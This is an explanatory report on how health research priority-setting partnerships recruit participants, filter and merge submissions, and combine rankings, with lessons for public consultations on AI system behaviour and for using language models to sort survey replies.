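The numbers of participants and questions vary widely. Nygaard, Halvorsrud and colleagues (2019), in *The James Lind Alliance process approach*, reviewed 37 studies that used the method. The smallest collection had 323 questions from 58 people, and the largest had 8,227 from 2,587 people. The reviewers cautioned that people with different health conditions are represented only if they have the capacity and resources to take part.

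The argument for ignoring numbers is weaker for the interim survey, because it counts votes. In *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) found that 20 to 30 people from a single group, such as patients or clinicians, may be enough for replicable results. But Delphi surveys are a different method, and "replicable" only means that the organisers would probably get the same result if they sampled again from the same pool. If the pool is a charity's newsletter readers, a second sample will repeat its bias.

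The workshop was too small to represent a population. Even if the organisers had picked the 27 participants at random, an even split among them would have a margin of error of about ±19 percentage points.

### How partnerships find people

Recruitment starts before the survey opens, when the steering group decides whom it needs to hear from. The James Lind Alliance suggests considering people whose first language is not English, people whose culture makes an illness hard to discuss, children, and anyone who lacks internet access or the skills to use it. It advises doing this while setting the budget, because reaching these groups can cost money. One partnership later told the Alliance that it should have planned more time with people who don't answer online questionnaires.

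The survey then usually stays open for two or three months, and partner organisations publicise it. *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK exercise that used partners' networks, social media, blogs and posters in hospices. A sepsis partnership also used national television and radio (McPeake, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025, *Top 10 research priorities for sepsis research*).

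The choice of partner organisations affects who replies. Sloane and colleagues chose not to approach charities for particular diseases, because one charity's supporters could have dominated the replies to a survey about children's emergency care in general. For *Identifying Research Priorities in Early Psychosis* (2026), Watson, Wood and colleagues ran an Australian exercise outside the JLA and recruited through their consortium's newsletter and members, social networks, conferences and specialist services. A young man who had stopped attending such a service, perhaps because he hated it, would have been unlikely to hear of the survey.

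While the survey is open, the steering group monitors who replies. Most surveys ask for details such as age group, location and profession, though the James Lind Alliance recommends asking few of these questions because they put people off. The group then directs its publicity at whoever is missing. Sloane and colleagues appealed at conferences for more replies from minority ethnic groups, and contacted charities and youth groups to reach children. *What Matters Most* (De Silva, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian partnership on childhood cancer in which a researcher interviewed young patients and their siblings during routine clinic visits at a Brisbane hospital and invited them to write or draw what they wondered about.

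The organisers choose the workshop participants last, mostly from people who volunteered during the surveys. Hudson and colleagues selected theirs by age, gender, location and type of experience. De Silva and colleagues received 83 applications for their workshop and judged 18 fraudulent, based on signs such as disconnected phone numbers and internet addresses outside Australia. They invited 30 of the remaining 65, and 27 took part. They paid participants with lived experience. Payment is fair to people giving up a day, but it may attract impostors.

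### Who took part in four recent partnerships

The table gives the share of participants at the first survey, the interim survey and the workshop. The sepsis percentages exclude people who did not answer the relevant question, and those for children's emergency care exclude 33 people who tested the first survey.

| Partnership | Participants | Women and girls | White | Health or care professionals |
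|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care (Hudson and colleagues) | 1,032 / 626 / 20 | 80% / 79% / 80% | 89% / 89% / 85% | 51% / 54% / 55% |
| Children's emergency care (Sloane and colleagues) | 305 / 542 / 27 | 64% / 65% / not reported | 88% / 86% / not reported | 70% / 73% / 56% |
| Sepsis (McPeake and colleagues) | 718 / 941 / 27 | 73% / 65% / 50% | 93% / 95% / 92% | 30% / 46% / 52% |
| Childhood cancer, Australia (De Silva and colleagues) | 229 / 474 / 27 | 80% / 76% / 74% | not reported | 30% / 29% / 41% |

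Women outnumber men in every survey. This may be partly because more women than men are carers and nurses, so an equal split would not necessarily be better. But there is no obvious reason why sepsis survivors and their families should be mostly women.

The 2021 census counted 82% of people in England and Wales as white, so the figure of 89% among participants suggests a moderate shortfall in minority ethnic participants. The shortfall is probably smaller relative to people near the end of life, because older people in Britain are more likely to be white than younger ones. Hudson and colleagues still judge that their exercise under-represented minority ethnic groups, men, sexual and gender minorities, and people whose first language is not English. Nobody asked to do the first survey in another language, but people who couldn't read the invitation would not have known to ask.

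Missing answers can make a published figure look more precise than it is. The published figure for the first sepsis survey was 93% white, but 380 of the 718 respondents left the ethnicity question blank. Depending on their ethnicity, the white share of all respondents could lie anywhere between 44% and 97%. It was probably near the top of that range, since only 22 of the 338 who answered gave an ethnicity other than white.

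The share of professionals varies most. It was at least 70% in the children's emergency care surveys, where the steering group had aimed to get only a quarter of the interim replies from people with lived experience. Sloane and colleagues scored the two groups separately and averaged the results so that the professionals' larger numbers didn't give them more influence.

None of the four participant tables covers education or income. The best evidence on education comes from a Dutch partnership on juvenile arthritis. Casper Schoemaker, who helped lead it, told the James Lind Alliance that people with more education were over-represented in the online surveys. When the team put paper forms in outpatient clinics, many people with less education replied.

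#### The people most affected

In three of these partnerships, the people most directly affected by the subject answered the surveys but did not attend the workshop. Ninety-two people with a life-limiting illness answered the first palliative care survey and 61 answered the second, but none came to the workshop in central London. The 20-member lived experience group that advised the project included one person with such an illness, 17 bereaved relatives and two carers.

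In the childhood cancer exercise, people aged 18 or under made up 13% of the first survey, 3% of the second and none of the workshop. De Silva and colleagues suspect that the long, wordy second survey tired young people, and note that they recruited less in clinics at that stage. Sepsis kills many older people, and 37 people aged 75 or over completed the interim sepsis survey, but none attended the workshop. McPeake and colleagues describe the workshop participants as representative of diversity in age and ethnicity, but their own figures do not support the claim about age.

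The category "lived experience" can hide this kind of loss. In the second palliative care survey, people with lived experience ranked managing restlessness, agitation and delirium eighth, while professionals ranked it 24th. Far more bereaved relatives and carers than ill people completed that survey, so the eighth place mainly reflects what families had seen, and dying people might rank it differently.

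### Nobody seems to have audited this across partnerships

Comparing past partnerships could show whether their participants are becoming more varied and which kinds of outreach work, but no such study appears to exist. Crocker, Ogden and Moore (2023), in *Priorities for Health and Care Research*, made an inventory of what 101 completed partnerships had published on the JLA's website or linked from it. The inventory covered items ranging from protocols to workshop cards, but had no separate category for breakdowns of participants by age, sex or ethnicity. Some of the journal articles and engagement summaries it lists may contain these figures.

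*Supporting equity and tackling inequality*, a review by Imison, Kaur and Dawson for the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds the JLA's central team, lists routine monitoring of inclusion in priority-setting among the improvements the institute could make. The existing advisers who responded to the institute's 2020–21 feedback survey were predominantly white, heterosexual and over 60, and 57% were women.

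Reviews of other kinds of patient involvement describe similar gaps. According to *Towards conceptualizing patients as partners in health systems*, few studies gave demographic details of the patients involved, and few of those compared these patients with the wider patient population. *A systematic review to identify research priority setting* covers exercises specifically about the health of Black and minority ethnic people, yet six studies reported no involvement of patients or the public from those groups, and another involved very few.

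The JLA could fix much of this with little effort by requiring one more document, a one-page table of participants at each stage, with the same categories every time and a row for missing answers.

### What outreach and quotas can repair

Outreach works when people are willing to take part but have not heard of the exercise or can't use the form. It changed the result in the Dutch arthritis partnership. Few children under 15 answered the first survey, so the team held two focus groups with 10- to 13-year-olds, who produced about 90 questions. Two more groups later ranked the long list. The children's first two choices reached the final Top 10. One of them had dropped out during the workshop, but participants restored it after hearing how highly the children had ranked it.

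A team can also find a gap late and do little about it. Sloane and colleagues noticed that professionals ranked a question about caring for children with darker skin much higher than the public did. Only 13 of the 144 patients, parents and carers in the interim survey were from an ethnic group other than white. When the team separately analysed the responses of everyone from those groups, the question ranked fifth. They told the workshop participants, most of whom were again white, but the question did not make the Top 10.

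The separate analysis was worth doing but is weaker than it looks, because about 50 of the 63 people in the interim survey who gave an ethnic group other than white must have been professionals. A fifth place among those 63 therefore reveals little about what the parents of Black or Asian children wanted. Giving the 13 lived-experience replies more weight would not have made them any more likely to be typical.

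A quota has a similar limit, because it fixes how many members of a group take part but not which ones. If the sepsis organisers had reserved three places for people over 75, they would probably have filled them with unusually fit people who could travel to a meeting. That would have been an improvement, because a fit 80-year-old knows things about recovering from sepsis that a 50-year-old doesn't, but it would still have left out 80-year-olds who went from hospital to a care home.

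Organisers have to change what they ask of the sickest people. A woman in a hospice may be unable to spend a day ranking 24 questions, but she might talk for ten minutes about two of them, and a facilitator could take her reasons to the workshop. For people with advanced dementia, organisers must rely on relatives, care staff and existing research. The first priority in the palliative care exercise was how people with dementia experience the end of life, but the published participant figures don't show whether anyone with dementia took part. Nineteen care home staff completed the exercise's first survey, four completed the second, and none came to the workshop.

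A son may want his mother sedated because he finds her agitation unbearable to watch, and a care home manager's view may be influenced by the need to fill a rota. Organisers should record these as the views of relatives and staff, not of the patient.

### Who is affected by an AI system

The hospital ward is a fairly easy case. The affected people are the patients, their families and the staff, and the hospital has lists of the patients and staff. An organiser could recruit much as a partnership does, with extra effort to reach patients who have recovered from delirium and gone home.

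A widely used chatbot has no such boundary. The developer can contact its account holders, but the system also affects people who have never opened it. An employer may use it to sort job applications, and a teacher may use it to mark the homework of nine-year-olds. The applicants and the pupils all have a stake in how it behaves. People in other countries use it in languages that the organisers don't speak, or are affected by the decisions of officials who use it. Some people avoid AI on principle and would ignore an invitation from an AI company.

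It helps to recruit for one question at a time. If the question is how a chatbot should respond when a teenager says she is hungry all the time because she has stopped eating, the relevant perspectives include those of teenagers who have had eating disorders, their parents and the clinicians who treat them. A representative sample of the world's population is unnecessary for this question and would include too few of these people. The organisers do need a representative sample if they want to claim that most people favour a particular answer, and something like a mandate if they want the result to bind people who disagree.

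### Open calls, random selection and quota panels

An open call, the JLA's usual approach, is the cheapest way to hear from people with rare experiences, because they come forward themselves. But it can't show what share of the public holds a view, and it is the easiest approach to manipulate. A cancer workshop with places for about 30 people attracted 18 fraudulent applications, and a well-publicised call to shape a commercial AI system would probably attract many more. Campaigners, admirers of the developer or its rivals could organise replies, and anyone could use a chatbot to write a thousand plausible submissions. Such manipulation matters less when the organisers are collecting questions than when they are counting votes.

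Random selection makes it much harder for a campaign to fill the group with its supporters. Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically send invitations to randomly chosen addresses, then pick from the people who accept so that the final group matches the population on features such as age and education. Suppose they send 10,000 letters, 400 people accept and 40 get a place. The 400 volunteered, so they probably have more free time and more interest in the subject than the 9,600 who didn't accept, and matching on age and education won't remove that difference.

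A small random sample can also miss a minority completely. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, the chance that 27 randomly chosen people include none of its members is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. For a minority that makes up 1%, the chance is about 76%. Address lists cover one country at most, leave out people without a home, and may treat a care home with 60 residents as a single address.

Random selection gives the members a fairer claim to decide, because everyone on the list had the same chance of an invitation and neither the company nor a campaign chose them. They have no mandate, since nobody voted for them, but a government that commissioned the exercise could lend them some of its own authority.

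Quota panels fill set numbers of places with people who have signed up for paid surveys. Developers and researchers like them because they are fast and can recruit in many countries. In an early example for AI, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. The British and American participants included samples matched to each country's census.

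PRISM recruited a much broader group than the usual pool of paid raters, but its samples from countries other than Britain and the United States were small. An average of 20 people per country would be too few to describe any country's population, and most countries had fewer than that because the large British and American samples raised the average. Participants also had to be adults, online and able to work in English.

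In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead studied a few countries in depth. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, Brazil, India, Italy and France, in several languages, with a sample meant to represent each country. People's preferences varied considerably more than the answers of the 21 models they tested. Who takes part therefore matters, since a narrow group could easily miss some of these differences. The survey averaged about 3,000 people per country, so the team could compare countries in a way that PRISM's sample did not allow. It did not include children or people from most of the world's countries.

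Someone running an exercise on a widely used AI system could combine these approaches. An open call with targeted outreach would collect the situations that trouble people. People in quota samples from several countries could then vote on the long list, which would show whether a concern is common and where. For the workshop, the organisers could draw names at random within each affected group, so that every group is included without anyone hand-picking the members. Children would need their own sessions, like the Dutch focus groups, and the organisers should share the children's ranking with the workshop before the adults begin.

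### Checking a claim of representativeness

A reader who comes across the word "representative" in a report of a priority-setting exercise can test it with these questions:

1. Do the organisers mean a mirror of a population, a full set of standpoints or a mandate? A workshop of 27 people can't support a percentage.
2. Which population do they have in mind, and do they compare the participants with it? For an illness, the right comparison is with people who have the illness.
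3. Do they give figures for every stage, including the workshop, and say how many people left each question blank?
4. Do they count patients separately from carers and bereaved relatives, or users of an AI system separately from other people it affects?
5. How many of the people with most to lose were present when the group agreed the final ranking?
6. Where the organisers found a gap, what did they do about it, and did the list change?
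7. How did they check that participants were who they said they were?

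## Setting the scope and turning submissions into a list

Recruiting a broad group achieves little if the organisers discard much of what it submits, because whoever sorts the replies to the first survey decides what everyone else can vote on later.

### What a diabetes partnership rejected

In spring 2010 a JLA partnership on type 1 diabetes, a lifelong condition in which the body stops making its own insulin, asked people which questions about treatments they wanted research to answer. 583 people sent 1,143 suggestions. The partnership rejected 249, about 22%, because they were not about treatment. Snow, Crocker and Crowe (2015), in *Missed opportunities for impact in patient and carer involvement*, reviewed the replies to find out who had made the rejected suggestions.

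| Group | People with at least one suggestion rejected |
|---|---|
| People with lived experience | 175 of 492 (35.6%) |
| Everyone else | 15 of 91 (16.5%) |
| Patients who were not carers | 129 of 384 (33.6%) |
| Carers who were not patients | 49 of 91 (53.8%) |
| Health professionals, a third of whom were also patients or carers | 22 of 97 (22.7%) |

The gap between people with lived experience and everyone else is 19 percentage points. Given the size of the groups, the plausible range is about 10 to 28 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the figures count people rather than suggestions, and people who sent in more suggestions had more chances of a rejection. Snow and colleagues also had no reliable data on age, ethnicity or education, and differences in these might explain part of the gap. The separate counts for patients and carers add up to 178, three more than the total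 for lived experience, so at least one published figure must be slightly wrong.

The partnership had restricted itself to treatments before the survey opened, partly because of how it was funded. Its organisers also wanted the final list to go into a national database of unanswered questions about treatments. An information specialist applied the rule and took doubtful cases to the steering group, which could consult a panel of people with type 1 diabetes but had no patient representative among its members at this stage. Snow, who had lived with the condition for over 25 years, joined later as a patient representative, and Crowe had facilitated the partnership, so two of the three authors were criticising a process they had taken part in.

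Many of the rejected suggestions were good research questions. People asked whether steroid inhalers for asthma could cause type 1 diabetes, how to stop the liver releasing glucose during stress, and why some hospitals were keener than others on insulin pumps. One person asked whether the disease still existed because drug manufacturers had an interest in keeping it going. Other suggestions would have been rejected under almost any rule, such as a request to know what kind of insulin the person submitting it was on. A few people offered to take part in research, and nobody followed up their offers.

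Snow and colleagues think "treatment" meant something different to people who lived with the condition. To a clinician, an insulin pump is a treatment, but a patient may also want to know how to get a pump prescribed and how other people will react to it. "Treatment" can even mean how doctors and officials treat patients. If Snow and colleagues are right, many people who broke the rule did so unknowingly.

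Thirty-four of the rejected suggestions used the word "cure" or "cured". Only people with lived experience had asked broadly whether anyone could find a cure. Participants at the final workshop noticed that the subject was missing and asked for it back. The partnership agreed to add it as an overarching priority, but reworded it to ask whether stem cell therapy is an effective treatment or cure. That version fits the rule because it names a treatment to test, but it is much narrower than the original question, since someone who wants a cure probably doesn't mind whether it comes from stem cells. The partnership restored no other type of question. Nobody had the chance to vote on questions about causes or prevention, so we can't know whether one would have reached the final list.

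This looks like professional capture at a stage where few people would look for it. The partnership applied the same rule to everyone, but professionals could satisfy it more easily because they already thought about diabetes in its terms.

The JLA now allows wider scopes, accepts questions about cures and has steering groups discuss exclusions with patients and carers earlier. After a 2017 consultation, it also replaced the term "treatment uncertainties" with "evidence uncertainties". The 2010 figures therefore describe an older version of the process, and someone would have to repeat the count on a recent partnership to find out whether the gap has closed.

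The James Lind Alliance warns that a wide scope brings in more questions, takes longer and needs more checking against existing research. It also tells steering groups to consider whether people will be able to rank the questions against each other. For example, it is hard to say whether a trial of a new insulin should take priority over a study of why employers discriminate against people with diabetes.

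### How stories became questions about pressure ulcers

A partnership on pressure ulcers (wounds that form when someone sits or lies in one position for too long), which ran from 2009 to 2013, shows the sorting in more detail. Madden and Morley (2016), who both worked on it, describe each stage, including what went badly, in *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership*.

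The organisers logged 359 sources of submissions, counting each survey reply, email, tweet or public event as one. Of the 180 people who replied online, 43% were health professionals, 37% were patients and about 11% were carers. Another 83 people returned paper forms, about half of them patients. The patients who answered were generally younger than other people with pressure ulcers and more likely to live at home, so the team visited two care homes late in the process. Most residents didn't want to deal with the ethics paperwork, and the one or two at risk found it hard to discuss an ulcer they might never get.

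Many people sent stories instead of questions. One woman wrote that her husband, who was paralysed by multiple sclerosis, had had two ulcers for more than eight years. One had almost healed, but the other bled whenever he sat up and always got worse when he went into respite care. He no longer wanted to go out. Madden replied with six questions that the email seemed to raise, and asked the woman whether these were the ones she most wanted answered. Two were about particular dressings, and the rest were about the position of the ulcer, his posture, his cushions and mattresses, and whether better pain relief would make him want to go out again. On the phone, the woman said the questions interested her, but she most wanted to know how to make the ulcer heal and whether surgery could do it safely.

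If she had filled in an anonymous form, nobody would have found that out, and the six questions would have replaced hers. The diabetes partnership could not contact respondents again because its survey was anonymous. Organisers can avoid this by letting people leave contact details and asking at least some of them whether the summary matches what they meant.

A third of respondents used an optional tool in the online form that helped them write a question in four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. For example, someone might ask whether one type of cushion (intervention) prevents ulcers (outcome) better than another (comparison) in people who use wheelchairs (population). Researchers use this format, known as PICO, to design trials. It produces questions that a trial can answer, but it steers people towards treatments that a trial can compare. A question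 about why respite care made an ulcer worse, for instance, doesn't fit easily.

The team reworded submissions in the PICO format where possible and combined duplicates, which left 960 uncertainties. To avoid reading too much into the submissions, different coders handled the same submission and compared their results. Steering group members also followed a sample of submissions from the original words to the finished question. They judged individually whether each interpretation was justified, then discussed their disagreements. Other organisers could easily copy this second check, because patients and carers can do it without training in coding.

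About 72% of the 960 uncertainties were within the partnership's scope, which was the effects of treatment, prevention or ways of organising care. A reviewer checked whether any had already been answered and found a reliable answer to only one. The team then ranked the rest by how often patients, carers and professionals had each raised them, and merged similar ones again. In the interim survey, 141 people rated the questions from 1 to 10 and gave most of them above-average scores. One patient said it was hard not to rate every question as very important because they all were.

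Some questions had come from only one of the three groups. To decide which of these to keep, the organisers held votes at public events, where 50 professionals but only six patients and four carers took part. A workshop for eight people from a service user network gave patients another chance to choose. Thirty questions went to the final meeting, which agreed on twelve priorities instead of the usual ten. Some patients and carers there felt that particular professionals were not listening to them.

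### What merging lost

The top priority was "How effective is repositioning in the prevention of pressure ulcers?" It combined questions about people who lie in bed with questions about people who sit in wheelchairs. Some participants had asked whether carers should turn a patient every two hours or every four, and how far this depended on the mattress. Others had asked about tilting the bed, or how to lift someone from a chair without damaging the skin. They also wanted research to measure different results, including lost sleep and the effects on a partner who usually shares the bed.

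Two people could have voted for that priority while wanting quite different studies. Madden and Morley report that the organisers worried at first about reading things into submissions, and later about losing details that would help someone design a trial. Merging was hard to avoid, because nobody can rank 960 items and listing one concern as several items would have split its votes.

The funder then found the priorities too broad. Staff from the National Institute for Health Research's evaluation centre came to a steering group meeting, hoping to turn the list into a brief for researchers. They already had a breakdown of what lay behind each topic but wanted the steering group to narrow the twelve priorities to specific questions. The steering group declined because its funding was ending and it had no mandate to speak for everyone with pressure ulcers. Its members also thought that interpreting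 the priorities further would undo the care they had taken to stay close to what people said. They wanted each research team to justify its own reading of a priority and show how patients had helped with it.

Both positions were reasonable, but nobody had decided beforehand whose job this was. Madden and Morley later tried to find out what had come of the meeting and got no answer. Before the sorting begins, an organiser should ask whoever will use the list how specific its items need to be. The organiser should also budget for some patients and carers to help interpret the ranking afterwards.

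### Who convenes, who pays and who sorts

Anyone can propose a JLA partnership. The person or group that first approaches the JLA usually leads it, and so has a say in its scope before most participants have heard of it. A team of wound care researchers started the pressure ulcer partnership. A charity, the Insulin Dependent Diabetes Trust, provided the core funding for the diabetes partnership, but the restriction to treatments still excluded many patients' questions. Patients therefore need to help write the scope rule, even when the convener sympathises with them. It would be sensible to try the rule on a few dozen real submissions before making it final.

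The James Lind Alliance (JLA) excludes companies from voting and says a partnership should not take funds directly from a business that could profit from the result. It makes an exception for commercial providers of care, such as high street pharmacists, who can join a steering group if the partnership says so publicly but can't help rank the questions. The pressure ulcer partnership welcomed company representatives as partners but kept them off its steering group. It also turned down offers of resources and other support from several makers of wound care devices.

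The partnership couldn't afford to build its own survey software, and it abandoned the work in care homes for lack of time and money. Refusing company money was still the right choice, because most treatments for pressure ulcers are devices, and device makers had an obvious interest in which devices the list mentioned. An organiser who intends to do the same needs to find other funding.

The James Lind Alliance acknowledges that the information specialist's merging of submissions is subjective. It requires the steering group, including its patient and carer members, to approve the list of out-of-scope submissions before the interim vote.

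Publishing the rejected submissions lets outsiders judge whether the scope was fair, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. The pressure ulcer partnership put 220 questions that were not about interventions on its website and asked people to report how they used them. When Madden and Morley wrote their account, no one had replied. It seems better to find a recipient in advance. A partnership on scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, excluded questions about causes but passed them to a foundation that funds such research. Organisers who plan to share submissions should say so in the survey, since some people will have included details they don't want shared more widely.

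### Using language models to sort submissions

Sorting submissions takes weeks, but a language model can produce a first version in minutes. *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises* (Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan, 2025) suggests that such tools could make the exercises faster and cheaper, but notes that it is hard to see how a model reaches its decisions. Two tests from 2026 give some idea of how well models sort, though neither used submissions to a priority-setting partnership.

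In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and five human coders each sort a random sample of 903 answers that PhD students across Europe had written to six open survey questions. Each sorted the answers into codes and grouped the codes into broader themes. The team measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which checks, for every pair of answers, whether two sorters both grouped them together or both kept them apart. Random sorting scores about 0 and identical sorting scores 1. Agreement averaged 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes.

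Agreement varied widely around these averages, depending on the survey question. For codes, it was 0.85 for the answers to "anything else" but only 0.35 for answers about how to improve students' finances. Only one human coder worked on each survey question, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed. The team reports a human consistency of 0.68, but this compares a coder's themes with the same coder's codes. All the coders said that the model's sorting reflected their own and that they would support using it again. This is encouraging, though they gave this opinion after seeing the model's answers.

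Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, compared four models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on which foods shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. All four were good at telling whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, averaging 93% to 96% accuracy on the 150 comments that people had checked. They differed much more in naming each comment's main argument. Mistral's model found an average of 137 different themes, and GPT-5.4 found an average of 237. Changing the model generally made more difference than rewording the instructions.

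For a partnership, this suggests that a model might make clear yes-or-no decisions reliably but still produce a very different list from another model when it merges questions. Testing its accuracy on the yes-or-no decisions would not reveal this problem. A more capable model would not necessarily remove it, because there may be several sensible ways to group the same comments.

Najera and colleagues also gave the models a fixed set of 17 categories written by experts. The deepest disagreements disappeared, but the team argues that the categories had only hidden them. A comment that made several arguments still had to go under one heading. The diabetes partnership's rule about treatments similarly made the sorting more consistent by letting it reflect less of what people had said.

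In another part of the study, one human annotator labelled 40 of the comments, saw the models' labels, and could then revise the original labels. The revised labels often described a comment in a way that none of the models had. Such a small test gives only a hint, but it supports the team's proposal to run several models and have people review the submissions on which the models disagree. A partnership could also have people review a random sample of the rest, since all the models might miss the same thing.

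At least one priority-setting exercise has already used a model in this way. *A modular digital method for eliciting multi-actor demand to prioritize agrifood research* (2026) describes how the organisers used GPT-5.0 to group records of farming innovations and standardise their wording. They treated its output as provisional, kept a link from each item to its source and had experts validate the results. A partnership could adopt the same safeguards, but patients and carers would need to do some of the checking, because experts may share the assumptions that led to the diabetes rejections.

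JLA partnerships could run a better test because they already keep their summary questions linked to the original submissions. A researcher could give those submissions to several models, compare the lists they produce, and ask participants which list best reflects what they said.

### When the answers on offer are too alike

When an exercise asks people to choose among sample answers, whoever writes those answers has much the same power as whoever sorts the submissions in a partnership. A person who dislikes every answer can only pick the least bad one, and the developer will record that choice as a preference.

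The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, who worked mostly at Meta, measured how serious this problem is. They wrote 60 everyday requests and prepared three answers to each, chosen to reflect different values. Most sets varied along one of two scales, either from traditional and religious values to secular ones, or from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. Participants picked their favourite from these three answers and a standard answer from one of Meta's models. In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales.

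The team then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all their answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, where only 41% of people's scores fell. Developers usually collect preference data by having a model answer the same request several times. When the team had a model answer each request four times, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no traditional answer or no answer that stressed security.

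Some users who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss might want it to mention their faith, and others might want purely secular comfort. If all four answers on offer are secular, a religious user's choice shows only which secular answer she minds least. The developer could collect a million such choices from a perfectly representative sample and still not learn that some users wanted an answer that mentioned their faith.

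To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers together that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%. They then trained models to favour each kind of value. With ordinary answer sets the training barely worked, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the more varied sets, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the preferred answers and judged the results. The experiments therefore show that models can learn such preferences when the answers vary enough, but not how well the training would work with people's own choices.

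The team then used varied answers to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. People explained their choice in their own words for 44% of the comparisons. An organiser should invite such explanations too, and should also let people reject all the answers and write a better one, because asking a model for "diverse values" leaves the choice of values to the model. Even with this remedy, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer.

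### When a developer convenes the exercise

A developer that runs a public exercise on its own system is in much the same position as a dressing manufacturer would be if it ran the pressure ulcer partnership. The developer writes the scope and chooses who sorts the submissions. It can also remove statements before anyone votes on them, as the organisers of Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project could when the public proposed principles for a chatbot. Company staff might act in good faith and still lose much of what people said, as the diabetes partnership did.

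Suppose the company behind the hospital ward's AI system asks patients, relatives and nurses how the system should talk to people who are confused. It might receive these submissions:

| Submission | Within the scope? | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't let it pretend to be my dad" | Yes | The developer |
| "Who can read what my mother tells it?" | Doubtful | The hospital and the developer |
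| "Did anyone test it on people with dementia?" | No | The developer and the regulator |
| "Why is there no nurse at night?" | No | The hospital |

The company could truthfully mark the last two as off topic. Both are awkward for whoever sold or bought the system, and relatives are more likely to send them than staff are. An outsider could check whether relatives' submissions are rejected more often by repeating Snow's count, which needs only a record of who sent each submission and whether the sorters rejected it. If the sorters rejected relatives' submissions twice as often as nurses', the steering group should review the scope rule before the vote.

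Merging submissions needs the same scrutiny. One relative might write that the system must never lie to her mother. Another might write that her father should not have to hear every hour, as if for the first time, that his wife is dead. Someone sorting the submissions could merge these into "How should the system balance honesty and kindness?" Most people would vote for that, and the developer could then answer it however it liked. The merged question omits the most useful detail, that a patient with delirium may forget the news and grieve again each time. Keeping the original submissions attached to each item would preserve it.

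A developer that sorts the submissions with its own model has an interest in the result, and people outside the company can't easily check the work. The model might also reword submissions in line with its usual values. Zhang and colleagues tested how models answer requests, so their results don't show that this happens in sorting. Even so, an organiser should check whether religious submissions still sound religious afterwards.

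It is safest for a hospital, university or public body to convene the exercise, with a steering group that includes patients and carers. A developer could contribute money through an independent fund. However, a company that had no part in the design may ignore the result, or find it as hard to use as the research funder found the twelve priorities on pressure ulcers. The developer can reduce that risk by stating publicly, before the survey opens, what its system can do and how specific an item must be for its staff to act on it. The steering group would then decide how much of that advice to follow.

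## Combining many rankings into one

An aggregation rule is a procedure for turning many people's rankings or votes into one result. The choice of rule can change which item comes first, even if nobody changes their mind. A partnership uses one rule for the interim survey and another for the workshop. A developer that trains a model on people's choices also uses an aggregation rule, whether or not its staff think of it that way.

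### How a partnership counts

In the interim survey, each person usually picks ten questions. Some partnerships also ask people to rank the ten, and then give 10 points to a first choice, 9 to a second, and so on down to 1. The James Lind Alliance advises against asking people to rate every question on a scale, because the scores are too close together to separate the questions. The pressure ulcer partnership had this problem when it asked for ratings from 1 to 10.

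The organisers keep a separate tally for each group and convert it into position scores. A partnership on oral and dental health had 38 questions, so the professionals' most popular question got 38 points, the next got 37, and the least popular got 1. The team did the same for patients, carers and the public as a single group, then added the two scores. This gives a group of 50 people as much influence as a group of 500. It also discards the margins, because a group's top question gets one point more than the runner-up whether it leads by 2 votes or 200.

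At the workshop, each small group ranks the whole shortlist. The facilitators add up each question's ranks, and the question with the lowest total comes first. New groups then revise the combined order, and the facilitators add up the ranks again. Crowe and colleagues describe up to three such rounds. If the full group can't agree on the final order, it can vote.

### Adding ranks is a Borda count

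The workshop's method is a Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in eighteenth-century France. Each voter ranks all the items, and an item earns one point for every item the voter places below it. With m items, first place is worth m − 1 points and last place is worth nothing. If n voters give an item the ranks r₁ to rₙ, its score is:

Borda score = (m − r₁) + (m − r₂) + … + (m − rₙ) = nm − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

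Since nm is the same for every item, the item with the highest Borda score has the lowest total of ranks. In a partnership's workshop, each of the three small groups counts as one voter, though together they contain about 27 people.

A Borda count favours items that everyone finds acceptable. Suppose two of the groups rank a question about restraints first out of 25 and the third group ranks it 20th, for a total of 22. A question about staff training that all three groups rank seventh has a lower total, 21, so it finishes ahead even though no group ranked it first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note the classic complaint that the method favours bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

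The interim survey is only partly a Borda count, even where people rank their ten choices. Someone who ranks ten of 60 questions gives the other 50 no points, so the organisers can't distinguish the question she would have ranked 11th from one she thinks is a waste of money.

### How much weight each group gets

Suppose 500 professionals, 400 patients and 100 carers answer an interim survey. The table shows how many of them pick each of two questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, the last column averages the three groups' percentages instead of using position scores.

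| Question | Professionals | Patients | Carers | Everyone pooled | Equal weight for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 30% | 20% | 44% | 37% |
| Y | 30% | 45% | 70% | 40% | 48% |

X wins if the organisers count every participant equally, but Y wins if they give each of the three groups a third of the influence. In the second case, 100 carers have the same total influence as 500 professionals or 400 patients, so each carer counts five times as much as a professional and four times as much as a patient.

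The organisers could also treat patients and carers as a single group. Each side would then have 500 people, every person would have the same weight, and X would win again. The James Lind Alliance describes both arrangements in its guidance, with three tallies in one place and two in another. An organiser's choice between them may determine the winner.

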